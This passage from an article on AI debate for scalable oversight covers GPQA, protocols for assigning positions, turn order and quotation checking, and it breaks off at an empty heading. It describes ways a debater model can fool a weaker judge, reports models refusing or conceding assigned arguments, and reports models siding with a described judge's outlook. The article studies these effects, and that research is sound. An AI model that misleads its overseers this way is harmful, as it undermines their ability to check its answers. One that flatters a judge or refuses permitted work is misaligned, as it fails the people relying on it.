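# Protocols for Language-Model Debate on Graduate-Level Science Questions

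## Debate, judges and graduate-level science questions

Debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less about the subject than they do follows the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tried it with language models, often using graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

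Debate addresses a problem that researchers call scalable oversight. Developers train language models partly on human feedback, by having people rate answers and pushing the model toward the kind they rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks directly. They cannot perform others but can recognise success on sight, as with a robot doing a backflip. The hardest tasks have answers that people can neither produce nor check, because the explanation is too hard to follow or the flaw in it too subtle to spot. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might be just as hard to judge and might have flaws of its own. In debate, the systems keep criticising each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to decide.

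### The game proposed in 2018

Debate is a game between two agents, with a human judge. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, one each per round, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent only for winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the debate game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, and nobody has listed every consideration for and against the two places. The debate follows a single line of argument, in which each side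 picks the reply most damaging to the other. If the agents are strong, the result on that line is evidence about the lines they left out, much as a single game of Go between two strong players is evidence about which opening move was better. A novice can score the finished game without understanding the moves. An agent that switches its answer partway through the debate, for example to Hawaii, loses.

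Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, an agent defending a false answer has to keep hiding its flaws while its opponent needs to expose only one, and the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

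The theoretical support for debate protocols comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work problems take. The argument replaces the human judge with a program H that reads a question q and returns true or false in time that grows only polynomially with the length of its input. Alone, H can settle questions in the class P. If an agent may supply a supporting statement x for H to check, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true", which defines a class one level above NP. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, best play lets H settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

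Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false. Bob identifies a false count, Alice splits that half and gives new counts, and they repeat this until one number remains, which the judge tests. A range of about a million numbers takes about twenty halvings. The judge can catch any false total this way by adding, subtracting and checking only one number.

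Irving and colleagues called these arguments only analogies, since human judges are not programs and trained models do not play perfectly. In their single, modest experiment, two agents argued over which digit a picture showed by revealing pixels to a simple image classifier, which acted as judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four.

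In the prime-counting game, an honest Alice must know the true count before she starts, which may take an enormous amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the original framework lets the honest side simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They designed new protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on work at New York University and Anthropic, raised two practical doubts. The simplest sound argument for an answer may be too complex for any human judge, and people may have blind spots that no amount of practice at judging removes.

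### Roles and baselines

In debate experiments with language models, a debater is a model that argues to a judge for one answer. The judge, a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and gives the final answer. The experimenter holds the answer key and counts how often the judge is right.

Debate is compared with two baselines, direct question answering and consultancy. In direct question answering the judge answers alone, so debate helps only if it makes the judge more accurate than this. In consultancy a single model argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. This is a weak baseline, because in those cases the judge hears only an argument for the wrong answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used consultancy to simulate a bad case of training on human feedback, in which the raters cannot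 tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. After training, a model can state its answer without a debate. Kenton and colleagues prompted existing models to play the parts, without training them through debate, and measured how well the judge did. They described this measure as a proxy for how useful debate would be in training.

A debate experiment needs questions that someone can answer reliably but the judge cannot. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual arrangement, called sandwiching, which tests whether AI help under a given protocol raises non-expert judges to the level of experts. If it does, there is some reason to expect the same protocol to raise experts above their own level, where no answer key exists.

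### How GPQA was built

In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues, most of them at New York University, released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of questions made for this purpose. Bowman, a co-author, introduced it as a better testbed for debate. People with PhD-level training in a subfield of biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same subfield then tried them, to confirm that an expert could find the answer. Finally, the team gave the questions to skilled people from other fields, such as a physicist answering a chemistry question, and let them use the web.

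"Google-proof" refers to the non-experts' results. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that non-experts averaged more than 30 minutes per question and reached 34% accuracy. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gives 25%. The experts reached 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

One question Bowman showed starts from a reaction of methylcyclopentadiene, mentions a bright yellow intermediate, and asks how many chemically distinct isomers make up the final product. A chemist who has worked with such compounds may know what the colour implies, but many papers on them might never mention it. Bowman called this sort of knowledge tradecraft and said the questions that worked well rely heavily on it.

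*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives the sizes of GPQA's three nested sets as 546 questions (extended), 448 (main) and 198 (Diamond). Diamond contains the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Leaderboards often print the accuracy figures of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts next to Diamond, but those figures fit the full set better. The experts who checked the Diamond questions must have scored far above 65% on them, because a question was included only if they answered it correctly.

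The gap between experts and diligent non-experts makes GPQA attractive for debate. Earlier experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could see only the excerpts they quoted. Bowman described two drawbacks. In a long enough debate, the debaters end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can then read it and ignore the arguments. The stories are also on the web, so the experimenters had to keep their judges offline. A GPQA judge working alone will probably fail even with a browser and a whole afternoon, so if such a judge does well after a debate, the debate is the likely reason.

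In December 2023, Bowman planned to run debates between language models on GPQA, as a step toward questions at the frontier of human knowledge. Human judges would decide between two options, and training would reward each debater according to the judge's confidence in its answer. A judge who had heard no fully satisfactory case could stay at 50–50, even if one side had performed well. The models of the time were too weak for this plan. GPT-4 with web search scored 39% on GPQA, and Bowman said in the slides that full demonstrations would wait for better models.

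### Scores since 2023

OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, against an expert baseline of 70%. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* table with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers in 198.

Evaluators have largely stopped using GPQA to compare the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described it in May as "clearly saturated", meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish strong models. Vals AI no longer adds new releases to its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, where the top three models all scored between 94% and 96%. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its composite index.

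Flawed questions may account for some of the last few percent. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), faculty and graduate researchers reviewed the answers that six widely used physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Most of the cases they audited were due to grading errors, incorrect reference solutions or ambiguous questions. A faulty answer key is especially harmful in a debate experiment, because the debater with the sound argument is scored as defending a falsehood, and a judge who sees through the bad argument is scored as mistaken.

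Two newer benchmarks offer harder questions. SuperGPQA (Du and colleagues, 2025) covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) puts the best score on it in late 2025 at 63.56%. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, explains that language models had passed 90% on popular tests, which left too little to measure. The best models scored below 10% on the new questions when *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first presented them.

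Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have since risen much as they did on GPQA. Anthropic released a new model in November 2026 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the new model 74.2% on the exam, against 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These models could use tools, which may explain part of the rise since early 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) has replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version. For debate research, the original exam still leaves some room for improvement, since the strongest models miss at least a quarter of its questions but almost none of GPQA's.

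Given these scores, a debate on GPQA now tests something different from what it would have tested in 2023. Two debaters built on GPT-4 would often both have been guessing then, and the one with the right answer could not have been relied on to find the flaw in the other's argument. A debater built on a leading model of late 2026 nearly always knows the answer, so when the experimenter assigns it the wrong option, it is usually defending something it would reject if asked directly. That is close to the situation in the 2018 claim about lying and refuting. The debaters' grasp of the science is therefore rarely the limiting factor on these questions, and the gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judge matters more. With a human non-expert as judge, that gap is very large, roughly 96% against 34%. It is probably larger still on Diamond, which kept only questions that most non-experts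 had missed. With a model as judge, the experimenter has to create the gap by choosing a weaker model. Kenton and colleagues included a case in which Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself, and they thought the result was of little use for understanding oversight on questions where all sides saw the same material.

### Information gaps and capability gaps

A judge can be at a disadvantage to the debaters in two ways. In an information gap, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. In a capability gap, debaters and judge see the same material, but the debaters are better at the subject. QuALITY debates and the 2018 experiment with pixels both involve an information gap. Kenton and colleagues objected that such a gap is artificial, because a judge given the text would need much less help. They expected the lasting differences between people and very capable AI to also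 include reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge.

Debate experiments have used GPQA to create two kinds of gap between debaters and judge. In one version, GPQA-Extractive, the debaters receive an article that explains the answer. The judge does not see the article, but a tool checks whether each passage a debater quotes appears in it. In the other version, there is no article. Everyone sees the question and two possible answers, and the judge has to follow the chemistry or physics well enough to tell which argument is sound. Results from one version do not automatically carry over to the other, even though the questions come from the same benchmark.

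The main difference between an information gap and a capability gap is verified quotation. With an information gap, the judge has some statements that are certainly in the source, and a debater who misquotes gets caught. With a capability gap, the judge has no such statements. If one debater says an intermediate is yellow and the other says it is colourless, a judge outside the field cannot tell who is right. Irving and colleagues noticed this difficulty in 2018, when they wrote that two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin. Questions that depend on tradecraft carry this risk, since the deciding fact may not be written down anywhere the judge could look. Debate has better prospects where the disagreement depends on a step the judge can check, such as a conservation law or a line of arithmetic.

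## How a question is turned into two opposing positions

A GPQA question has four options but a debate has two sides, so the experimenter must first choose two positions and assign them to the debaters. Researchers have used four methods to do this. The choice of method affects how often the correct answer is one of the two positions, how accurate a judge could be without reading the debate, and whether the debaters argue for answers they would give on their own.

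### Keeping one right and one wrong option

The simplest method is to reduce a four-option question to two options. Kenton and colleagues kept the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option, and gave each debater one of them to defend. Neither debater could switch sides, so this is assigned debate. When both debaters are copies of one model, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates won by the copy defending the correct answer.

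Cutting the options from four to two raises the accuracy of blind guessing from 25% to 50%, so it raises the score of any judge that guesses on some questions. If a judge knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy rises from k + (1 − k)/4 to k + (1 − k)/2. GPQA's non-experts scored 34% with four options, which corresponds to k = 0.12 and would become 56% with two. GPT-4's 39% would become about 59%. A judge as strong as GPT-4 that scores 59% after a two-option debate may therefore have learned nothing from it. The direct question answering baseline has to use the same two options, as it did in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues.

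The choice of the wrong option, or distractor, also affects the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge can see that one of the wrong options is absurd but cannot choose among the other three options. With all four options, this judge is right a third of the time. With one distractor picked at random, the judge sees the absurd option in a third of cases and answers correctly, and it guesses between two options in the rest. Its accuracy is then 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or 67%. If the experimenter always kept a plausible distractor, it would be 50%. A weak distractor also makes the debate easy, because a debater that has to defend a negative mass, for example, can make few arguments that withstand a reply.

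Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose annotators had marked the best distractor for each question. They used that distractor in every debate instead of picking one at random. They also discarded questions that make no sense with two options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. On GPQA, an experimenter could do something similar by keeping the wrong option that weaker models choose most often. The debates would be harder than average, but a judge's success in them would be better evidence that debate had helped.

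Even with a good distractor, some answers are easier to defend than others. When Khan and colleagues compared two different debaters, they ran each question twice, swapping the debaters' answers the second time, and averaged the two win rates.

The answer key guarantees that one of the two debaters is right, whichever distractor the experimenter picks. When a judge oversees an AI system on an unsolved problem, both debaters may be wrong.

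### Letting one debater choose

In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it chooses, and the other, the antagonist, must defend the remaining option. Kenton and colleagues introduced this format but ran no new debates for it. They asked the debater model each question directly, then returned to their earlier assigned debates and labelled the copy that had defended the model's own answer as the protagonist. The protagonist therefore argued under the same instructions as its opponent and was not told that the answer was its own choice.

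The model chose correctly on 84% of questions in the five datasets without a source text, which include GPQA. GPQA was one of the hardest of the five, so the model's accuracy on it was probably lower. A judge who ignored the debate and always sided with the protagonist would have scored 84% across the five datasets. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of open debate. It is more useful to measure how often judges reject the protagonist's answer when it is wrong, which they did much more often in open debate than in open consultancy.

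If judges in an open debate do worse when the protagonist is wrong, the cause may be harder questions, a persuasive protagonist, or both. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder than average, as Kenton and colleagues suggested when discussing open consultancy. The antagonist is a copy of the same model, so it always argues against the answer it would have chosen, even when its assigned answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues proposed that future work let both debaters choose their answers, even if they choose the same one.

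### Waiting for models to disagree

An experimenter can avoid assigning answers by using two different models and keeping only the questions on which they disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* had two models answer each question independently, with written reasoning, and kept the question only if their answers differed and one of them was correct. On GPQA, this left 126 questions for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 101 for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model then defended its own answer in the debates.

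This removes the need for a model to argue against its own answer, but it introduces an imbalance because one model is right more often than the other. On the 126 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 60.3% of the time and GPT-4o 39.7%. On the 101 questions, Kimi K2 Thinking was right 65.4% of the time and GLM-4.6 34.7%. A judge who recognised the stronger model's writing and always agreed with it would score about 60% or 65% without following any of the science.

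The researchers checked for this by randomly dropping questions until the two models in each pair were right about equally often. Debate accuracy on GPQA fell by between 4 and 7 percentage points in all four combinations of judge and debaters. With GPT-4o-mini judging the first pair, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 56.5%. The samples are small, but a drop in all four cases suggests that the judges had benefited from one debater being right more often. The study's main comparison, between debate and a protocol in which models may change their minds, gave much the same result after rebalancing.

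The filter also lowers the baseline. Judges who worked alone scored between 22.8% and 26.2% on the GPQA questions that survived, about the same as guessing among four options. A judge who read the debate had only two candidates to choose from, so guessing would have given 50%. Most of any gain from 25% to near 50% therefore comes from learning which two options to consider, and a list of the two answers would supply that information as well as a debate does.

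Two kinds of question never reach the judge. When both models give the same wrong answer, they have nothing to debate. These shared errors may be the most dangerous for oversight, because nothing flags them. When the models give two different wrong answers, the experimenter uses the answer key to find and remove the question, which would be impossible for open problems because they have no answer key.

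### A critic with no answer of its own

Proposer-critic debate uses a single answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which the proposer writes its own solution to a problem, and a critic reads it and records whether it agrees. Both then argue for their positions, which they may not change, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. If the critic agrees with the solution, both debaters win when it is correct and can both lose when it is incorrect.

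The method needs no answer options, so it suits open-ended problems. Elasky and colleagues tested it on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, whose solutions a program can check. They did not test it on science questions. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five debater-judge pairs.

Unlike in a two-option debate, rejecting a solution here does not identify the right answer. On a GPQA question, a correct rejection would still leave three options. In some debates there is also no dispute, because the critic agrees with the solution. If that solution is wrong, the critic's agreement makes the judge's task harder.

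As in open debate, a judge can score well by simply agreeing. The debater models of Elasky and colleagues solved between 60% and 74% of the problems when asked directly, so a judge who approved every solution would be right roughly that often. They therefore averaged the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones instead of using plain accuracy, which penalises a judge who always gives the same verdict.

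Elasky and colleagues also avoided assigned positions in their baseline. They argued that consultancy looks artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse, so they compared debate with open consultancy.

### Models that will not argue for a false answer

Assigned debate requires a debater to defend a false answer with full effort, but training language models to be honest interferes with this. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer, and called this self-defeating behaviour.

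Debaters had the most trouble defending wrong answers on questions with a short, checkable solution. In a long story, a debater can usually find passages that seem to support a wrong answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, and on the mathematics set AQuA, a persuasive proof of a wrong answer is much harder to write. A debater that could not produce one might give up, or might slip an error into its working and then point it out. Khan and colleagues could not prevent this on these sets with better prompts. Most GPQA questions in physics and many in chemistry are probably closer to the exam questions than to the stories, since the answer follows from a calculation or a mechanism.

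When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant prompt, concessions affected an additional 3% of all questions. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds when they asked it to improve an argument in response to criticism. They advised giving both debaters the same prompt and never telling a debater that its answer is wrong, because this makes it more likely to concede. Models also refused in New York University's debates about computer code.

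A debater can also fail to oppose the other side without conceding. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) were concerned that two truthful models would use vague language to drift toward the same claim, each wording it differently. They wrote a true and a false statement about each of the little-known scientific and technological developments in their debates. In one pair, the true statement was that United States policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the false one was that the policy focused on exploratory research. A truthful debater assigned the false statement could mention early research but admit that restrictions followed, which would leave the judge no disagreement to decide.

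To prevent this, Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with a broader position. The debater with the false statement had to argue as though supersonic aircraft had never existed. This keeps the two positions distinct, but it commits one debater to a bolder falsehood, which may be easier for its opponent to refute. This drift is less likely with GPQA's options, because a debater cannot easily blur the difference between two numbers or two molecules. However, a debater can still describe the correct method in full and then state the wrong result.

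### Whether weak opposition inflates the results

A debater that defends a false answer badly makes the judge's task easier. Suppose the debater with the wrong answer concedes in a fraction c of debates, and the judge always notices. If the judge's accuracy in the remaining debates is a, its overall accuracy is c + (1 − c)a. If the debater concedes in 20% of debates and the judge guesses in the rest, the judge scores 60%, which is ten points above chance, even though it did no better than chance when the false answer was defended.

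Khan and colleagues described an extreme case in which the debater on the wrong side always gives up. The judge then scores 100%, but the protocol is useless for questions the model doesn't know the answer to. A concession shows only what the model believes. If debaters gave up every answer they disbelieved, and only those, the judge would be exactly as accurate as the model, and the experimenter could simply have asked the model. Khan and colleagues therefore advised tuning debaters to win from both sides rather than to raise the judge's accuracy, which rises when one side gives up.

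Kenton and colleagues listed the same concern among their study's limitations. All their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have hampered the dishonest side. The team wanted to see the experiments repeated with helpful-only models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to be honest or to refuse harmful requests. Khan and colleagues also expected such models to make better debaters on exam-style questions, but neither team tested them. If judges' accuracy fell sharply with helpful-only debaters, much of the benefit found so far would be due to debaters' reluctance to argue for wrong answers.

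Some evidence counts against this explanation, although it comes from reading comprehension. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by sampling up to 32 arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. If truth had won mainly because of poor effort on the false side, this selection should have helped the false side catch up. Instead, the correct side's advantage grew. In consultancy, where no opponent replies, the same selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggested that honesty training had left the models poor at defending wrong answers, so they had more room to improve. The false side's handicap therefore seems to be real, but in these debates the opponent's replies more than offset the benefit of reducing it.

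This reassurance probably does not extend to GPQA. On tasks where everyone sees the same material, Kenton and colleagues found that each model was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. Khan and colleagues tried GPQA informally and found that their debaters, built on models of GPT-4's generation, lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case for either side.

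Models' reluctance to defend false answers most clearly inflates debate's lead over direct question answering, because that baseline has no debaters. Its effect on the comparison with consultancy is harder to predict, since a consultant that defends a false answer badly also misleads the judge less. The bias matters most to anyone who hopes to use debate in training, because a debater that concedes never wins, so training would probably remove the reluctance.

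### Whether models argue better for what they believe

In most experiments, "lying" means defending the answer that the key marks as wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, pointed out that a liar must also disbelieve the claim. A debater that sincerely holds a wrong answer may defend it just as well as its opponent defends the right one. Carro and colleagues used questions with no answer key to try to measure the effect of belief separately from the effect of truth.

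The researchers began with 300 subjective questions, 250 of them moral scenarios and 50 contested matters of opinion. The four debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and its most frequent answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. Each model debated each of the others from both sides of every question, with three turns per debater. The prompts forbade conceding. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

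Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a larger gap in points means a higher expected share of wins for the higher-rated player. Overall ratings ranged from +110.7 for o3 to −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a gap at which o3 would be expected to win about 76% of debates between the two. The researchers then rated each model separately for debates in which it argued for its belief and debates in which it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their belief. The same was true in consultancy, whether or not the model had chosen its side.

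Comparing the arguments themselves gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It more often rated the argument against the model's belief higher on relevance, clarity and use of evidence. Carro and colleagues suggested that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate text, as it can in people, though they doubted how far this comparison holds.

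The judge's own opinions may offer a simpler explanation. On average, 84.5% of the judge's 24 verdicts on each question favoured the same side, regardless of which models debated or which side each took. Carro and colleagues concluded that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. Language models often share moral views, so the side a debater believed in was probably often the side the judge already favoured. A debater could then win more often when defending its own belief without arguing any better. This would also explain how arguments rated higher in quality could lose. The study therefore shows that debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed, but it is weak evidence that disbelief makes a model a worse advocate.

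For science questions, the experiment would have to vary truth and belief separately. An experimenter could compare debates in which the model believes the true answer with debates in which it believes the false one, on questions of matched difficulty. The records from open debate already include both kinds of debate, but their questions are not matched.

Carro and colleagues also found a complication for open debate when they asked models which side they wanted to defend. If they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief, the model frequently picked the judge's side, but without a description of the judge, models rarely departed from their beliefs. An experimenter who wants the protagonist to defend what it believes should therefore ask for its answer before mentioning a judge or a contest, much as Kenton and colleagues did.

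### Which format answers which question

The table lists each format with the research question it can answer. It also gives the score a judge could get by ignoring the arguments and following a simple rule.

| Format | Score without reading the arguments | Research question |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned debate with two options | 50%, by guessing | Can a judge tell a true answer from a false one when each has an advocate? |
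| Open debate | 84% on the tasks without a source text in Kenton and colleagues, by siding with the protagonist | Does the judge correct a model's own mistakes or reinforce them? |
| Natural disagreement | 60% or 65% on GPQA, by siding with the stronger model | Which of two capable models should a judge believe when they differ? |
| Proposer-critic debate | Roughly 60% to 74% on code and puzzles in Elasky and colleagues, by approving everything | Should training reward this particular answer? |

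The meaning of a 65% accuracy therefore depends on how the positions were chosen. It is well above chance in an assigned debate, but when GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking debate the questions they disagree on, a judge could reach it by always trusting Kimi.

Current models do so well on GPQA that the choice of protocol is limited further. If a model misses only about seven of the 198 Diamond questions, the protagonist in open debate would defend a wrong answer only about seven times, and the critic in proposer-critic debate would have only about seven wrong answers to catch. Two different models at that level could disagree, with one model right, on at most about 14 questions, and some of those disagreements might be due to faulty answer keys. Assigned debate can still use all 198 questions.

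## Rounds, speaking order and rebuttals

Once the debaters have their positions, the experimenter decides how many times they speak and whether each may read the other's latest argument before speaking. Khan and colleagues settled on a three-round procedure for reading comprehension, which Kenton and colleagues adapted for GPQA and other tasks.

1. Opening arguments. Each debater writes some private reasoning and then, within a word limit, an argument for its answer. It knows which answer the opponent will defend but has not read the opponent's argument.
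2. Transcript update. A program strips out the private reasoning, adds both arguments to a shared transcript and shows the transcript to both debaters.
3. Rebuttals. In round two, each debater lists the biggest flaws in the opponent's opening and writes a critique. The program updates the transcript. In round three, each debater lists the criticisms it has received and answers them.
4. Verdict. The judge reads the question, the two answers and the whole transcript, then picks one answer.

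Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because a debater needs at least that many to criticise its opponent and then defend itself against criticism.

### Simultaneous and sequential turns

In this procedure the turns are simultaneous, so the debaters have read only the earlier rounds when they write their arguments. Kenton and colleagues called the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice's argument always comes before Bob's in the transcript, but Bob writes his without having seen hers. With sequential turns, Bob reads Alice's argument before writing his own.

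Turn order determines how many times debaters can reply to each other. In a simultaneous debate of N rounds, both debaters can reply in every round except the first, which gives 2(N − 1) replies. In a sequential debate, every turn except the first can be a reply, which gives 2N − 1. The difference is small over three rounds (four replies versus five), but a single round allows one reply if the debate is sequential and none if it is simultaneous. A one-round simultaneous debate is therefore almost the same as double consultancy, in which two models argue for different answers without reading each other's arguments.

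The complexity argument from 2018 relies on sequential turns, which give Bob an advantage because he speaks last. He could save a false claim for his final turn, when Alice can no longer rebut it. Simultaneous turns treat the debaters equally, but either can still make a false claim in the last round that goes unanswered.

Kenton and colleagues compared the two orders with Gemini Pro 1.5 as both debaters. They found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy and concluded that Bob's potential advantage from speaking last was unimportant. Average accuracy is a poor test of this because they had balanced the answer positions, so Bob defended the correct answer about half the time. Suppose speaking last adds ten points to a debater's chance of winning, and a judge would otherwise be right 65% of the time. The judge would then be right 75% of the time when the correct debater speaks last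 and 55% when the wrong one does, but the average would still be 65%. Detecting the advantage would require comparing how often Bob and Alice win.

### A debate in three rounds

An invented physics question shows what rebuttals can do. Two identical, non-interacting spin-1/2 fermions, such as electrons, share a one-dimensional box with impenetrable walls, and their spins are in the triplet state. What is their lowest total energy? A single particle in level n has energy n²E₁, so the two lowest levels are E₁ and 4E₁. Alice defends 5E₁, which is correct, and Bob defends 2E₁.

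In round one, Alice starts from the rule that the wavefunction of two identical fermions changes sign when the particles trade places. The wavefunction is a spatial part multiplied by a spin part. The triplet spin part stays the same under the exchange, so the spatial part must change sign. If both particles were in level 1, the spatial part would be φ₁(x₁)φ₁(x₂), which does not change sign. One particle must therefore move up to level 2, and the total energy is E₁ + 4E₁ = 5E₁.

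Bob opens with the exclusion principle, which lets two fermions share a level if their spins are opposite. Bob argues that the triplet includes a state with one spin up and one spin down, so both particles fit in level 1 and the total energy is 2E₁. This will sound right to anyone who remembers from school that each level holds two electrons.

By round two, Alice and Bob have read each other's openings. Alice points out that "one up, one down" can describe two different states. The singlet, ↑↓ − ↓↑, changes sign when the particles trade places, and the triplet state, ↑↓ + ↓↑, does not. Only the singlet allows both particles in level 1, so Bob's answer applies only to the singlet. Bob, meanwhile, attacks Alice's opening as needless formalism. He argues that exclusion forbids only particles that match in every respect, and that both electrons in a helium atom sit in the lowest level. He is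 right about helium, but its two electrons form a singlet.

In round three, Alice explains the helium case and identifies the crux of the disagreement, which is whether the triplet spin part changes sign under exchange. She swaps the arrows in ↑↓ + ↓↑ and gets ↓↑ + ↑↓, which is the same sum. Bob has read her distinction between the two states, so he can no longer argue that opposite spins are enough, but he can still claim that she has mixed up the names. He says that the triplet, not the singlet, is the combination that changes sign, so both particles may occupy level 1.

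The rebuttals have narrowed the dispute from energy levels to one property of one spin state. But Bob states his last claim as briefly and confidently as Alice states hers, and she has no turn left to answer it. Her arrow-swapping test shows how ↑↓ + ↓↑ behaves but does not prove that this state belongs to the triplet.

Narrowing a dispute is useful only if it ends on a point the judge can check. Here, a judge can tell that Bob is wrong by knowing that the triplet is a set of three states that behave the same way under exchange. Two spins have four independent combinations. Three of them, ↑↑, ↓↓ and ↑↓ + ↓↑, stay the same when the particles trade places, and only ↑↓ − ↓↑ changes sign. The triplet must therefore be symmetric, as Alice said. The judge also has to accept the sign rule for fermions, which Bob never disputed. If he had denied that rule instead, counting the states would not have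 helped, and a judge who knew no quantum mechanics would have had to guess.

### Checking quotations

In GPQA-Extractive, only the debaters see the article, which is an expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer. A debater places any passage it copies from the explanation between special markers. After each round, a program searches the explanation for exactly that text and relabels the passage as verified or unverified. Both debaters and the judge see the labels.

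Kenton and colleagues also told judges on these tasks not to trust unverified passages, or text that a debater had merely put in quotation marks. In Khan and colleagues' earlier version, the program ignored capitalization and punctuation when comparing the texts. Their judges still sometimes believed unverified quotations.

In the fermion debate, an expert's explanation would probably state that the triplet is symmetric. Alice could quote that sentence, and the program would mark the quote as verified. The judge could then reject Bob's claim about the names without counting spin states or knowing what a triplet is.

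The program checks only the wording of a passage, so a debater can still draw a false conclusion from a genuine quotation. Kenton and colleagues give an example from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, in which two debaters argued over whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both relied on the statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One correctly took this to mean that the ducts are separate, while the other argued that the cystic duct must be part of the common bile duct and therefore the same structure. The second debater had shortened the passage with an ellipsis, so the program marked it unverified even though the shortened version kept the original meaning.

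An expert's explanation also differs from the stories used in reading comprehension because it argues for one of the two answers. The honest debater can copy its reasoning, and perhaps its conclusion, while the dishonest debater has to quote it out of context. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that the explanation makes GPQA much simpler. A judge's success on GPQA-Extractive may therefore show little more than an ability to follow the verified passages.

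Khan and colleagues measured how much quotations contribute to debate on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and the judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations evidently helped the dishonest side more. If verified quotations provide most of the help to the judge on such tasks, later rounds can add little unless they introduce new passages.

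### Tests of longer and shorter debates

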